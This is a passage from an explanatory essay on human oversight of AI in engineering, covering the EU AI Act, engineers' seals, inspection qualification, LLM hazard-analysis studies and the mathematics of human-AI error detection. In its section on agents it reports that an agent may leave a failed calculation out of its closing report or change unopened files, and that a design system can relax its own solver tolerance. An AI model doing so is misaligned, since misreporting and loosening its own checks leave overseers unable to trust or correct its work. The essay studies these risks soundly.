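The article mentions automation bias particularly for systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions, which would make little sense if lawmakers had meant to exempt advisory systems.

A stop button adds little to a program that marks photographs, because nothing is moving. The power to disregard the output matters more, but an engineer has that power only if they can finish the inspection without the program. The duty on automation bias is also modest, because the supplier has to enable people to remain aware of the tendency but does not have to show that they resist it.

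Article 14 mainly covers design. Article 26 covers the organisation that uses the system, which must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them. An organisation that gave this role to an untrained inspector would therefore be in breach even if the supplier had met all of its own obligations.

These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from August 2026 because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. They will apply to the uses in Annex III from 2 December 2027 and to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. A supplier that has lawfully put at least one unit of a model on the market before the relevant date can keep selling the same type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that the position of public authorities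 is unclear, which is awkward for bridge inspection because public bodies own many bridges.

In aviation, rail and machinery, the AI Act works mostly through the industry's own safety law. The Omnibus added machinery to this group and obliges the Commission to write matching requirements into machinery law by August 2028. EASA's proposed rules would do the same for aviation, and EASA presents them as a response to the part of the Act that contains Article 14. An aircraft engineer is therefore more likely to encounter such requirements in an EASA rule than in the Act.

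### What an American engineer's seal means

U.S. states license professional engineers, and many engineering documents have no legal effect without a licensed engineer's signature and seal. Engineers may seal only work done under their *responsible charge*. The model law that state boards draw on defines this as direct control and personal supervision of the work, although the wording varies by state.

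In its position statement on responsible charge, the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) expects the engineer to be active from conception to completion, and to make the engineering decisions personally or direct the people who make them. An engineer who only reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them, without taking part in their development, does not meet this standard.

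In some draft-and-review arrangements, an AI system produces a complete design before the engineer sees it. The engineer is then in much the same position as one who stamps a stranger's drawings, however carefully he or she reads them. But the engineer can be involved earlier. In the wing-spar study, Tan fixed the requirements and acceptance rules before the model wrote any geometry, and made the engineering judgements afterwards. An engineer who works that way has a much better claim to have directed the design.

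NSPE's Board of Ethical Review addressed the use of AI in Case 24-02. In this hypothetical case, an environmental engineer uses AI to prepare a report on a contaminant and design documents for groundwater infrastructure, both for the same client. For the report, the engineer has a language model draft the text, then checks the key facts against professional journals and rewrites parts of it. For the design documents, the engineer uses an AI drafting tool they don't know well and gives its output only a high-level review. The client finds dimensions that don't line up and missing safety features, some of which local regulations require.

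The board accepted the use of AI for the report because the engineer was competent in the subject and had checked the text thoroughly, but it objected to the engineer putting the client's confidential information into an open AI tool without permission. It found that the engineer had failed to maintain responsible charge of the design documents. It saw no general duty to tell the client about the AI unless the contract required it.

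The same person signed both documents, so the difference was in the checking. Some of the worst faults in the design were omissions, which a high-level review is poorly suited to finding.

The American Society of Civil Engineers takes a similar position in Policy Statement 573, on AI and engineering responsibility. The Society says that AI can't be accountable for a design and doesn't replace a professional engineer's training, experience and judgement. According to the trade magazine The Construction Index, saying that the computer told you to do it will be no defence in court. The magazine also describes how Build.inc, a New York company that uses AI agents to choose sites for data centres, has an industry professional verify and sign each output before a customer receives it. Whether a step like that would amount to responsible charge for a sealed design would depend on what the professional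 had done before the final check.

Together, the requirements set a fairly definite standard for what an engineer must be able to do before signing, though no single rule lists it all. For an AI-drafted retaining wall design, for example, the engineer has to be competent to design such a wall without the tool. He or she should know where the soil strength and the loads came from, and why the chosen method suits the site. The engineer also needs to have checked the answer independently and gone through the applicable code for omissions. If a client asks why the wall has no drain behind it, the engineer can't just answer that the software didn't include one. The engineer must also be free to change the design or refuse to sign it.

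### Qualifying the inspector, the procedure and the software

Licensing establishes that an engineer is generally competent, but nondestructive testing has long required narrower evidence that a particular inspection can find particular flaws. This evidence has to cover the inspector, the written procedure and the equipment, because a skilled inspector with an unsuitable probe will miss cracks, as will a novice with a good one.

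ISO 9712, the international standard for certifying inspectors, has three levels. A level 1 inspector carries out tests under supervision, a level 2 inspector can also interpret the results against a standard, and a level 3 inspector can take responsibility for procedures. Candidates must pass examinations and have training, experience and adequate eyesight. For ultrasonic inspection at American nuclear plants, the engineering society ASME adds a performance test in Appendix VIII of Section XI of its code. Candidates inspect flawed specimens without knowing where the flaws are.

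European nuclear operators use the methodology of ENIQ, the European Network for Inspection and Qualification. It combines practical trials with a *technical justification*, a written case that uses physical reasoning, calculations and earlier results to show why the inspection should work. Nobody can manufacture a specimen for every possible crack, so a good part of the confidence in an inspection has to come from this written case. Open trials, in which the participants know about the flaws, usually test the procedure and equipment. Blind trials test the inspectors.

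ENIQ's Recommended Practice 13 extended this method to machine learning in 2021. The software must qualify as part of the inspection system, and the technical justification must cover how developers chose and labelled the training data. The test data must be separate from the training data, because a model could otherwise score well by recognising cracks it had already seen. The division of labour between software and inspector must also be clear, since the model's detection rate alone doesn't measure how well the two perform together.

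EPRI's proposed examination for reactor lids, which tests the software first and then the candidate, suits a filter arrangement. It can't predict how attentive the candidate will be in the third week of an outage, after hundreds of harmless flags.

In a paper for a September conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) wrote that a tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool should be qualified to a level that matches the risk. The established process for airborne software is similar. Tan notes that the level of qualification a tool needs depends on how it could affect the software and how critical that software is.

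Organisations outside aviation could use this principle to judge how much assurance their engineers' checks provide. In a filter arrangement, the analyst verifies only the flags, so a plant that depended on the filter would need strong evidence about the software itself. It would need less of that evidence if an engineer read everything independently. A quick look at a finished draft is neither full nor independent, so an organisation that relies on one instead of qualifying the tool still lacks the kind of check that could replace qualification.

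### Responsibility without the means to check

Critics object that requiring a signature can shift blame to the engineer while doing little for safety. Suppose an AI system drafts 200 calculation sheets and a firm gives one engineer an eight-hour day to approve them. The engineer has less than two and a half minutes for each sheet but can still sign all 200, and the file will show that a qualified person accepted every one. If a beam fails, the signature shows whom to blame. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, because the operator takes the blame and the technological system is protected.

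The European Data Protection Supervisor's TechDispatch on human oversight warns organisations against using the operator as a fallback when the system fails, and against relying on human checks to make up for a defective algorithm. It adopts four conditions for effective oversight from research by Sterz and colleagues. The operator must have a means of intervening, access to the information needed to evaluate the output, the agency to override it, and "fitting intentions", which here means actually trying to reduce the risk.

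According to the paper, the organisation is mainly responsible for meeting these conditions and should provide training, decent working conditions and enough time for each review. The paper also suggests that where operators rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were making the decisions itself. For the firm with 200 sheets, that would mean asking what evidence it would want before issuing the drafts without an engineer's review.

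One of its cases shows how formal authority to override an algorithm can have no practical effect. From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used an algorithm to sort unemployed people into three groups that received different levels of support. Advisers could change the result, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do so. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes because they feared scrutiny from their superiors. Delivery deadlines in an engineering office could have the same effect, even if nobody told engineers not to override the tool.

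This reply to the objection is sound but has limited force. The paper offers no legal interpretation, and its advice on time isn't a rule that an engineer could cite to an employer. Article 26 of the AI Act puts duties on the organisation, but only for high-risk systems and not before December 2027. American engineers have an older protection, because their licence allows them to refuse to seal work they haven't controlled. NSPE's code also requires them to notify the employer or client, and any other appropriate authority, if someone overrules their judgement in a way that endangers life or property. These powers are real, but engineers have to use them alone, often against the person who sets the deadline.

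## How generative systems and systems that learn in use differ

People often contrast an older kind of AI, which recognises patterns and stays fixed, with generative AI, which writes text and keeps changing. That contrast runs together three questions:

- Does the model change after release?
- Is its output open-ended? A *generative system* composes text, code or geometry, while a crack detector chooses from a fixed set of answers.
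- Can it act? An *agent* carries out steps itself, through software tools or equipment.

| System | Changes after release? | Open-ended output? | Can act? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crack detector with a fixed model | Only when someone approves a new version | No | No |
| Crack detector that retrains itself on inspectors' corrections | Yes | No | No |
| Language model that drafts a hazard analysis | The model usually stays fixed, but its instructions, documents and version can change | Yes | No |
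| Agent that edits a design and runs the calculations | As for the language model | Yes | Yes |

The self-updating detector is harder to validate than the fixed one, even though it isn't generative. A language model whose parameters haven't changed for a year can still write text that takes an engineer all day to check.

### How behaviour changes without retraining

Suppliers release most language models with fixed parameters and don't retrain them on each user's inputs. They may later use some conversations to train a successor, but an engineer's corrections to a draft generally don't change the model the engineer is using.

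The output can still change because a language model responds to all the text it receives, and the engineer types only part of it. The company that runs the tool adds standing instructions. Many tools also retrieve documents, so the drafts may change when someone replaces an old edition of a design standard in the company's files. Some tools store notes from earlier sessions and feed them back in, so two engineers can ask the same question and get different answers. The supplier may also move the tool to a new version of the model.

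Changing only a model's instructions can greatly affect its answers. In *SAFARI*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested nine language models on the hazard analysis that carmakers perform under the safety standard ISO 26262. Engineers give each hazard a level from A to D, with D the strictest, or "QM" if ordinary quality management is enough. When the models had three worked examples and a short instruction, they wrongly gave QM to 14.9% of the hazards that engineers had placed at levels A to C. When the researchers also asked the models to write out their reasoning first, the figure rose to 41.0%. A software team could add this request to a tool as an apparent improvement without telling the engineers who use it.

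A record of each run at least makes such changes visible. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) built a hazard-analysis tool that logs the model version and settings, along with a digital fingerprint of the instructions and of the system description. If two analyses of the same braking system disagree, an engineer can check whether the instructions changed between them, but can't tell from the log which analysis is better. A striking improvement in one of the researchers' early experiments disappeared when they repeated it under controlled settings, which gave them their own reason to value repeatability.

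### What 300 clean results support

In the framework behind the wing-spar study, Tan asks for 299 error-free outputs before anyone claims an error rate of at most 1%. If a system gets a fraction *p* of cases wrong and the cases are independent, the chance that *n* cases all come out right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. At an error rate of 1%, the chance of 299 error-free cases is 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. A run of 299 error-free cases therefore gives 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 1%.

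For large *n*, setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 gives an upper limit on *p* of about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. The limit is 3% after 100 cases without an error and 1% after 300. A single error among the 300 raises it to about 1.6%.

The limit applies only under the conditions of the test. Three hundred photographs of one girder on one afternoon share the same light, paint and camera, so they count as far fewer than 300 independent cases. Results on steel girders don't support a claim about concrete decks. Tan notes that such guarantees also depend on the configuration of the system that produced the outputs. Strictly speaking, the count restarts from zero when the model or its instructions change. The old results no longer justify a numerical limit, though they may still be a reason for optimism, since a new version is often better than the last.

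A system that learns in use may change too often for any one version to build up enough verified cases to show that its error rate is low. Suppose a crack detector retrains itself every week and inspectors verify 100 of its results in that time. Even if they find no errors, they can conclude with 95% confidence only that this version's error rate is below about 3%, though the true rate may be far lower.

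One solution is to run every new version on the same 300 photographs with known answers, much as EPRI's team did with its benchmark data. A program can compare the detector's boxes with the known cracks overnight, although the set becomes less useful if developers tune the model to do well on it. Checking open-ended output takes much more work. If the system writes hazard analyses, each new version produces 300 new documents, and engineers may have to read them all.

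### Approving a model that will change

Aviation and medical regulators both treat change after release as a separate problem. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap for AI safety distinguishes *learned* AI, which finishes training before it enters service, from *learning* AI, which continues to train in operation. A learned model can go through something like the usual approval process because the version in service is the one the regulator examined. The frozen models used in nuclear inspection are learned AI.

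The US Food and Drug Administration offers a middle course for medical devices, the *predetermined change control plan*. The manufacturer describes in advance which changes it plans to make, how it will test them and how they could affect safety. If the agency accepts the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A maker of crack detectors could similarly agree to retrain its model only for new types of weld, and to release the new version only if it finds at least as many flaws as the old one in a sealed set of specimens.

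An engineering firm that rents a language model would struggle to write such a plan, because the supplier decides what changes and when. Relins and Birks (2026), in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, argue that approving one version of a general-purpose model gives no assurance about later versions. New models arrived quickly in 2026. *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms* (2026), a paper on robots controlled by language models, cites five safety documents for new models from September alone, covering Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol.

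The same list dates the document for a preview of GPT-5.6 to June. A team that began testing that model then, grading five hazard analyses a day, would have needed 60 working days to reach 300, and by then GPT-6 was out. The team could keep using the model it had tested for as long as the supplier offered it, but the newer one was probably more capable.

### Looking for what is missing

An engineer can check a box drawn by a crack detector by looking at one place in one picture. To check a 40-line hazard analysis written by a generative system, the engineer has to judge all 40 lines and also consider whether a hazard is missing, with nothing on the page to indicate the omission.

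Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, explains why reviewers tend to neglect the search for hazards missing from a draft. Checking what is on the page has a clear end and produces visible progress, while searching for omissions is open-ended and may find nothing. The draft also suggests what counts as a hazard. In Siddique's example of a care robot for elderly people, a draft about collisions and mechanical failures could be correct in every line but leave out how a person with dementia might respond to the robot. By the usual definitions, a tool that produces a plausible but incomplete list isn't malfunctioning, so a qualification test that looks for wrong output might pass it. The paper is theoretical and includes no measurements of reviewers.

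Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, found an omission of this sort when five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, assessed sensor readings in 60 scenarios. The models were almost perfect at reporting a single reading above its safety limit, but they consistently gave no precautionary warning when several readings were high together and each was below its own limit. Every statement in such a report could be true, and an engineer who checked each reading against its limit would agree with it. These models are now old, so the study is better evidence of how an omission escapes review than of what current models miss.

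Automatic scoring doesn't solve the problem either. In *PermitGPT*, Ameen, Aktar and colleagues (2026) trained three models to list the hazards, permits and neighbourhood effects of building work in New York. Because the same hazard can be correctly described in several ways, they compared the output with reference texts, and the three models scored between 0.770 and 0.775 on a common measure of similarity in meaning. A city official can't tell from such a score whether the list for a particular demolition has left out asbestos.

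Designers can make some omissions visible. *Traceable LLM-Generated Hazard Scenarios for Operational Safety Analysis of Aviation Systems* (2026) describes a generator that bases its scenarios on NASA's collection of aviation incident reports and gives the analyst evidence for reviewing the scenarios it lists. The tool by Tetteh and colleagues addresses omissions. It follows Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding commands that would be dangerous in some situation, such as a brake command that comes too late. For every command from every controller, the tool creates four slots, one for each way a command can be unsafe under STPA. The language model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip one unnoticed.

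The slots depend on a list of controllers and commands that the language model writes freely at an earlier step. If that list omits the maintenance technician who can switch off the brakes, the program creates no slots for them, and the finished analysis will still look complete. An engineer should check the list of controllers first. The full analysis is also long. In the researchers' tests, models from five suppliers produced between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. At five minutes each, an engineer would need more than 15 hours to review 183.

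### How well language models analyse hazards

In *Using ChatGPT to do STPA* (June 2024), Thomas described giving ChatGPT the STPA handbook and asking it to analyse a generic satellite. He had heard of teams already using ChatGPT this way on safety-critical systems, but could find no careful study of its strengths and limitations. According to Siddique's summary of a 2024 study by Charalampidou, Zeleskidis and Dokas, an expert had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 produced.

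In *Safety Analysis in the Era of Large Language Models*, Qi, Zhao and colleagues (2023) applied ChatGPT to an automatic emergency brake and a system that manages electricity demand. They concluded that ChatGPT might be inadequate without human intervention, but could do better than experts if people designed the collaboration carefully. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out analyses on their own, and found weaknesses in both.

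In *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, on a hazard and operability study (HAZOP). In this method from the chemical industry, a team goes through a plant drawing and asks what would happen at each point if, for example, the flow stopped or the pressure rose. The models produced worksheets from the same drawing, and these scored above 86% for similarity to one that experts had prepared. Only 19% to 37% of the scenarios were valid, however, so the similarity score was a poor guide to quality. The safeguards were mostly procedures for staff to follow, with little variety in other ways of reducing the risk.

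The study appeared in February 2026, but GPT-4o dates from 2024. The SAFARI test by Wu and colleagues, from September 2026, is a better guide to recent systems because it includes GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It uses 3,000 cases from real automotive projects, all concerning a car that produces drive force when it shouldn't. The researchers kept 1,000 of these cases for testing. The models first described the hazard, then rated how severe the harm could be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. A table in the standard converts those ratings into the safety level.

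The models identified the people at risk almost perfectly in most runs, but they were much worse at linking the malfunction to the particular situation, with a best score of 0.2 out of 1. In one example, the engineers described a car on a downhill road with another vehicle 33 metres ahead. The model generated a scenario in which the car "unexpectedly accelerates on a straight urban road" and hits the vehicle ahead. The scenario reads well but leaves out the slope and the distance, which affect whether the driver can stop in time.

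The models did even worse on the safety levels. GPT-5.5 did best, scoring 0.261 on a measure that counts rare levels as heavily as common ones and equals 1 for perfect answers. A handful of fixed rules about speed, weather and distance scored 0.171, better than 5 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt. Disagreement among experts probably explains little of the models' poor performance, since two engineers who reviewed the cases separately agreed about 90% of the time.

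Some safety levels were too high and others too low. For a pedestrian crossing 33 metres ahead of a car that was already slowing down, one model gave the driver's control a much worse rating than the engineers had, which raised the level from B to D. That would make the car more expensive to develop. Wrongly choosing QM is more dangerous, because the hazard then gets no special safety requirements.

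The test covers only one malfunction, and GPT-5.5 already has successors that may do better. It supports using models of that generation to suggest hazards while engineers assign the ratings themselves. It does not support having an engineer skim a column of ratings and correct those that look odd.

### The argument that review becomes incoherent

Sam Relins and Daniel Birks, who study policing at the University of Leeds, argued in July 2026 that human review can work for a narrow tool but becomes incoherent when a general-purpose model does the analysis itself. Their argument doesn't depend on reviewers being lazy or badly trained, so it would apply to engineers too.

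A narrow tool and its user do different jobs. A face-matching program gives a score and has a known error rate. An officer then considers things the program has no access to, such as whether the suspect was in another city, and doesn't need to repeat the program's work. A language model that summarises a case file produces what the officer would otherwise have written. To find an error in the summary, the officer has to know the right analysis or work it out. Relins and Birks argue that an officer who already knows the right analysis doesn't need the summary, and one who doesn't must redo the work to check it, so an organisation can save time or check the summary meaningfully, but not both.

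They add that the model's own explanations don't help, because a language model can justify any answer fluently, and research they cite found that such justifications often don't reflect what produced the answer. They also hold that a tool with one button for summarising witness statements is still a general-purpose system if a general-purpose model does the summarising. They want police forces to prefer narrow tools where these are viable, and to pause operational use of general-purpose models until researchers have developed suitable tests.

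In engineering, the argument is strongest for omissions. To find a hazard missing from the draft, an engineer has to redo much of the original analysis. That won't happen if management allows only an hour for the review because the draft took a minute.

But for many engineering products, checking an answer takes far less work than producing it, and the argument depends on the two taking about the same. Finding a good shape for a steel frame may take months, while a calculation can show within hours that a given frame is too weak. The draft can also help a capable reviewer, despite the claim that such a reviewer doesn't need it. An engineer who could write a good hazard analysis alone will still miss things, and a model's list might include one of them. This benefit is most likely if the engineer writes a list before reading the model's.

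### Generating first and checking by fixed means

If a reliable program checks the generator's output, the generator's unpredictability doesn't matter much. The wing-spar study used this approach for one script. *Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design* (Yu, Tao and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the floating steel foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine.

In one system, a language model turns written requirements into a specification and then selects which engineering program to run next. One program removes steel where it carries little load and adds it where stresses are high. Another adjusts the dimensions, and a simulator tests the result under wind and waves. If a stress exceeds its limit or a calculation fails, the language model selects a correction and the system tries again. The model can call only approved programs, and the system checks each program's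 inputs before running it.

An automatic scorer then rates each candidate for capacity, steel use, cost, ease of construction and fatigue life. The search stops when a design scores at least 85 out of 100 overall and 60 in every category. The best design scored 91. It used 8.1% less steel per megawatt than TuQiang, which more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years for a turbine of the same size.

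Yu and colleagues submitted this design to the China Classification Society, which certifies ships and offshore structures. An expert panel questioned it in three rounds, first on the design basis and stability, then on strength and fatigue life, and finally on moorings and behaviour in extreme conditions. After some refinements, the society granted approval in principle. This approval covers only the concept, so detailed design, inspection during construction and final approval are still to come.

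The case answers part of the policing argument well. The panel could examine the result without repeating the search. It worked from drawings, calculation reports and published rules, as it would for a design by people, and the team could use the system's records to trace each question back to the calculation behind it. A police officer with a fluent case summary has no comparable documents or records to check it against.

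The certificate is weak evidence for the automatic scorer. Yu and colleagues say that it confirms the scorer's threshold, but they submitted only one design, the one with the highest score. With one success in one trial, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 95%. Nobody knows whether the society would have approved a design that scored 86 or 70. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score, so the case for safety rests mainly on the simulations and the panel.

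The system can also loosen one of its own checks. When a calculation doesn't settle on an answer, one permitted correction is to relax the solver's tolerance. Engineers do this too, sometimes for good reasons, but Tan's rule for the wing spar was useful because nothing could change it during the run. The correction comes from a fixed list and the system logs it, so a reviewer who knows to look can find it. The simulations also have limits, and the researchers say that breaking waves and similar local effects still need wave-tank tests or calculations that take a great deal of computing power.

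Some makers of electronic instruments use AI only while building the device. Brian Neff, an engineer at Liquid Instruments, told EEWorld about a product that helps users create measuring instruments for a reconfigurable chip. A user might ask for a device that detects a particular drone's radio signal near 2.4 gigahertz in under 100 milliseconds. The AI helps write a specification and then a test plan, and the user reviews both before the software generates the instrument. Once on the chip, the instrument is meant to always give the same output for the same signal.

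A generative AI designs the instrument, but the finished instrument has a fixed design and a narrow output. An engineer can test it on 300 known signals, and the result stays valid when the supplier updates the AI. Neff is describing his own company's product and gives no error rates. He told EEWorld that AI should never have final authority over requirements, validation criteria, acceptance or risk. But the AI helps draft the specification and the tests, so a condition it overlooks could be missing from both. For example, if nobody thinks of a second radio on the same frequency, the instrument may pass every test and still fail in the field.

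Relins and Birks anticipate this difficulty, citing a 2025 study of AI-written code in which programs that passed their automatic tests were often still unfit for use. As with the wing spar, someone still has to decide whether the tests cover the right things. No program can check whether a hazard analysis is complete, so the policing argument still largely holds there.

### When the system can act

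An agent makes review harder because it produces a long series of steps as well as a result, and it produces them faster than anyone can read them. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a person would have to follow, among other things, the agent's plans, its written reasoning, the programs it calls and the inputs it gives them.

An agent updating a bridge model might ask an engineer to approve each of 200 steps. This is formally human-in-the-loop, since nothing happens until the engineer agrees. But most requests will be harmless, and after the first hundred the engineer may be approving them without reading, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. If the engineer instead gives the agent general permission and watches it work, the arrangement becomes human-on-the-loop, and a wrong step can take effect before anyone stops it.

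Reviewing only the final result has its own risks. An agent may have changed a file that the engineer has no reason to open, or left a failed calculation out of its closing report. Mitchell and colleagues also report that experienced programmers take shortcuts when they supervise agents, such as treating the agent's plan as a reliable account of what it will do. If a supplier later trains a model on users' approvals, careless approvals could teach it that poor steps are acceptable.

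The paper is a position paper and doesn't measure how often engineers approve bad steps. Its proposed remedies include deliberate pauses at important moments, staff rotation and practice that maintains people's own skills.

Another possible remedy is to limit what the agent can affect, as in the wind-turbine system. That agent ran simulations and changed digital models, so a bad step mostly wasted computing time. Nothing reached a shipyard, and a person remained accountable for submitting the design. An organisation that limits its agents in this way can let them run hundreds of trial calculations without approval, and ask an engineer to decide only when a drawing is about to leave the system. The engineer then has one decision to prepare for and can give it the time that 200 approvals would have taken.

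## When checking reduces errors: the mathematics

An engineer's check can remove false calls, catch defects the software missed, or wrongly dismiss defects the software found. Which effect is largest depends on what the engineer and the software each examine and how often each is wrong. An invented example is enough to show most of this.

Suppose an inspection produces 10,000 images, 20 of which show a defect. A model finds 95% of the defects and falsely flags 5% of the defect-free images. It therefore flags 19 images with defects and about 499 without, so its precision is 19 in 518, or 3.7%. The model classifies about 95% of the images correctly, but because defect-free images outnumber the others 499 to 1, even a modest false-call rate produces far more false flags than correct ones. An engineer who reads all the images without the model finds 80% of the defects, or 16.

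### What each arrangement finds

In a filter arrangement, the engineer opens only the 518 flagged images. If the engineer confirms 90% of the defects the model flags, the detection rate is 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%, or about 17 defects. The engineer finds more defects this way than working alone and reads about a twentieth as many images, but the detection rate is still below the model's 95%. On average, the model misses one defect and the engineer dismisses 1.9 that it flagged, so a team that wants to find more defects should first ask why the engineer rejects correct flags.

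The engineer helps here by removing false calls. If the engineer dismisses 98% of them, about ten remain, and the precision of the final list rises from 3.7% to 63%.

Suppose the engineer looks at all 10,000 images with the model's marks on them, as Sandia's operators can. If the engineer finds 80% of the defects that the model left unmarked, as when working alone, the detection rate is 0.855 + 0.05 × 0.80 = 89.5%. If the absence of a mark makes the engineer less careful and the 80% drops to 20%, the detection rate is 86.5%. That is hardly better than with the filter, and the engineer has to read about 19 times as many images.

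Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, analysed this arrangement for doctors who read breast X-rays with software that marks suspicious features. They split the chance of a miss into two parts:

P(miss) = P(software marks it) × P(reader misses it, given a mark) + P(software misses it) × P(reader misses it, given no mark)

With a flawless model, only the first part remains. In the inspection example, the engineer would still dismiss 10% of the defects, and improving the model would change that only if it also changed how the engineer treats flags.

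A numerical example by Strigini and colleagues shows how little a better machine can achieve. It divides cancers into easy ones, which make up 90% of those in the field, and difficult ones. The reader and software together miss 18.9% of cancers. Cutting the software's misses on easy cases to a tenth lowers the total only to 18.7%, because readers do almost as well on those cases without a correct mark from the software. The same improvement on the difficult cases, though they are rarer, lowers it to 17.1%. The figures are hypothetical, but Strigini and colleagues chose them to be realistic in size.

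Independent reading does better in theory. If the engineer and the model each read everything and the organisation keeps every finding, a defect escapes only when both miss it. Together they find 1 − 0.05 × 0.20 = 99% of defects.

Keeping every finding also means keeping every false call, so in practice someone has to settle the disagreements. On average, both readers find 15.2 of the 20 defects, only one of them finds another 4.6, and neither finds the last 0.2. If the person who settles disagreements upholds 90% of the real findings in dispute, the detection rate falls from 99% to 96.7%. Most of the missed defects are then ones that a reader had reported.

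### Shared blind spots

The 99% figure also depends on the engineer being no more likely to miss a defect the model missed than to miss any other defect. This is doubtful when both look at the same image. A crack in deep shadow is hard for a person to see and probably hard for a model too. Reading the image separately stops the engineer from copying the model's opinion, but it doesn't make the crack easier to see.

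Strigini and colleagues add a term for this. The chance that the model and the engineer both miss a defect is the product of their miss rates plus the covariance, which is positive if the defects that are difficult for one tend to be difficult for the other. Suppose that 16 of the 20 defects are plain and four are faint. The model finds all the plain ones and misses a quarter of the faint ones. The engineer misses an eighth of the plain ones and half of the faint ones. Their overall miss rates are still 5% and 20%, but the chance that both miss a defect is now 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 2.5%, up from 1%, so the pair finds 97.5% of the defects.

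*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals?* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) expresses the same quantity through the correlation ρ between the two readers' errors. If their error rates are *e* and *f*, the chance that both are wrong is *ef* + ρ√(*e*(1 − *e*)*f*(1 − *f*)). For the inspection example this comes to 0.01 + 0.087ρ. The plain and faint defects correspond to a correlation of only about 0.17, but that raises the chance from 0.01 to about 0.025. At about 0.46, the highest correlation these error rates allow, the engineer misses everything the model misses.

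Nuclear risk analysts have had a rough way of allowing for such links since 1983. Their handbook method, THERP, uses five levels of dependence to set how much one failure raises the probability of the next. It was written for successive human actions, so applying it to a model and an engineer is an adaptation, but doing so shows how much these links matter.

| Assumed dependence | Engineer's miss rate on defects the model missed | Defects the pair finds |
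|---|---|---|
| Zero | 20% | 99% |
| Low | 24% | 98.8% |
| Moderate | 31.4% | 98.4% |
| High | 60% | 97% |
| Complete | 100% | 95% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, note that the handbook gave no documented basis for the values of these levels and recommended revising them once data became available, yet analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Low, moderate and high dependence move the probability of a second failure 5%, 14.3% and 50% of the way to certainty. When Yang and Park estimated this percentage for eight pairs of actions by students on a reactor simulator, they got values from about 20% to 100%. Each estimate rests on 12 to 16 trials and one or two joint failures, so the numbers are very uncertain. A plant that wants to claim 99% for its own inspection needs to measure how often its analysts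 find the flaws that its software misses.

### The best alarm setting for the pair

The inspection model's 5% false-call rate is a choice. In signal detection theory, each image produces a score, and defective images tend to score higher than sound ones, though the two ranges overlap. If the scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width, the same model could run at any of these settings, depending on its threshold:

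| False-call rate | Defects the model flags | False flags | Share of real flags the engineer must confirm for the pair to find 85.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 83.2% | 100 | Impossible |
| 2% | 89.2% | 200 | 95.9% |
| 5% | 95.0% | 499 | 90.0% |
| 10% | 97.8% | 998 | 87.5% |

For a model working alone, the best setting depends on how common defects are and how serious each kind of error is. The 5% setting is best if a missed defect is 499 times as serious as a false call.

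Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, modelled alarms that alert a human operator, as in factories, flight decks and power-plant control rooms. The alarm and the operator both monitor the same process through noisy, partly correlated channels, and the operator decides whether to look into an alarm and whether to confirm it. They found that the usual practice of setting the threshold to suit the alarm alone does not give the best result for the alarm and operator together. Their combined performance depended heavily on how the operator's monitoring strategy interacted with the alarm's threshold.

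In the inspection example, raising the false-call rate from 5% to 10% lets the model flag half a defect more on average but doubles the false flags. If the extra false flags make the engineer more dismissive, so that the engineer confirms 85% of real flags instead of 90%, the pair's detection rate drops from 85.5% to 83.1%. At a 2% false-call rate, the model flags fewer defects, but if the engineer has only 200 false flags to read and confirms 97% of the real flags, the pair finds 86.5% of all defects.

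There is also an argument for a lower threshold. If an engineer can dismiss a false call in a minute, it wastes much less than if it led straight to a repair, so an organisation can tolerate more false calls. Which effect is larger depends on how steeply the engineer's confirmation rate falls as false calls accumulate, and only experiments with people can measure that.

The best alert threshold may also depend on the person. Gadala, Strigini and Ayton (2021), in *Improving Human Decisions by Adjusting the Alerting Thresholds for Computer Alerting Tools*, had 47 people correct text with a simulated spell-checker at different thresholds. On the easier passages, a more sensitive setting cut the errors of the more able participants by 30%, but the better setting varied with both ability and difficulty. Participants weren't significantly more likely to prefer the setting that suited them better.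 According to *The Intricacies of User Adjustments of Alerting Thresholds* (2017), users choose badly because they react strongly to false alarms and have trouble collecting the information they would need. Correcting spelling is very different from inspecting welds, so the 30% won't carry over. Still, letting each inspector pick a comfortable threshold looks like a poor substitute for testing inspector and software together.

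### A model of four ways to analyse hazards

Siddique built a mathematical model of hazard analysis, where the main danger is an omission, to compare four arrangements of engineer and AI. It measures quality as the share of all safety issues that reach the final analysis. In the model, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the issues and the AI alone finds 65%.

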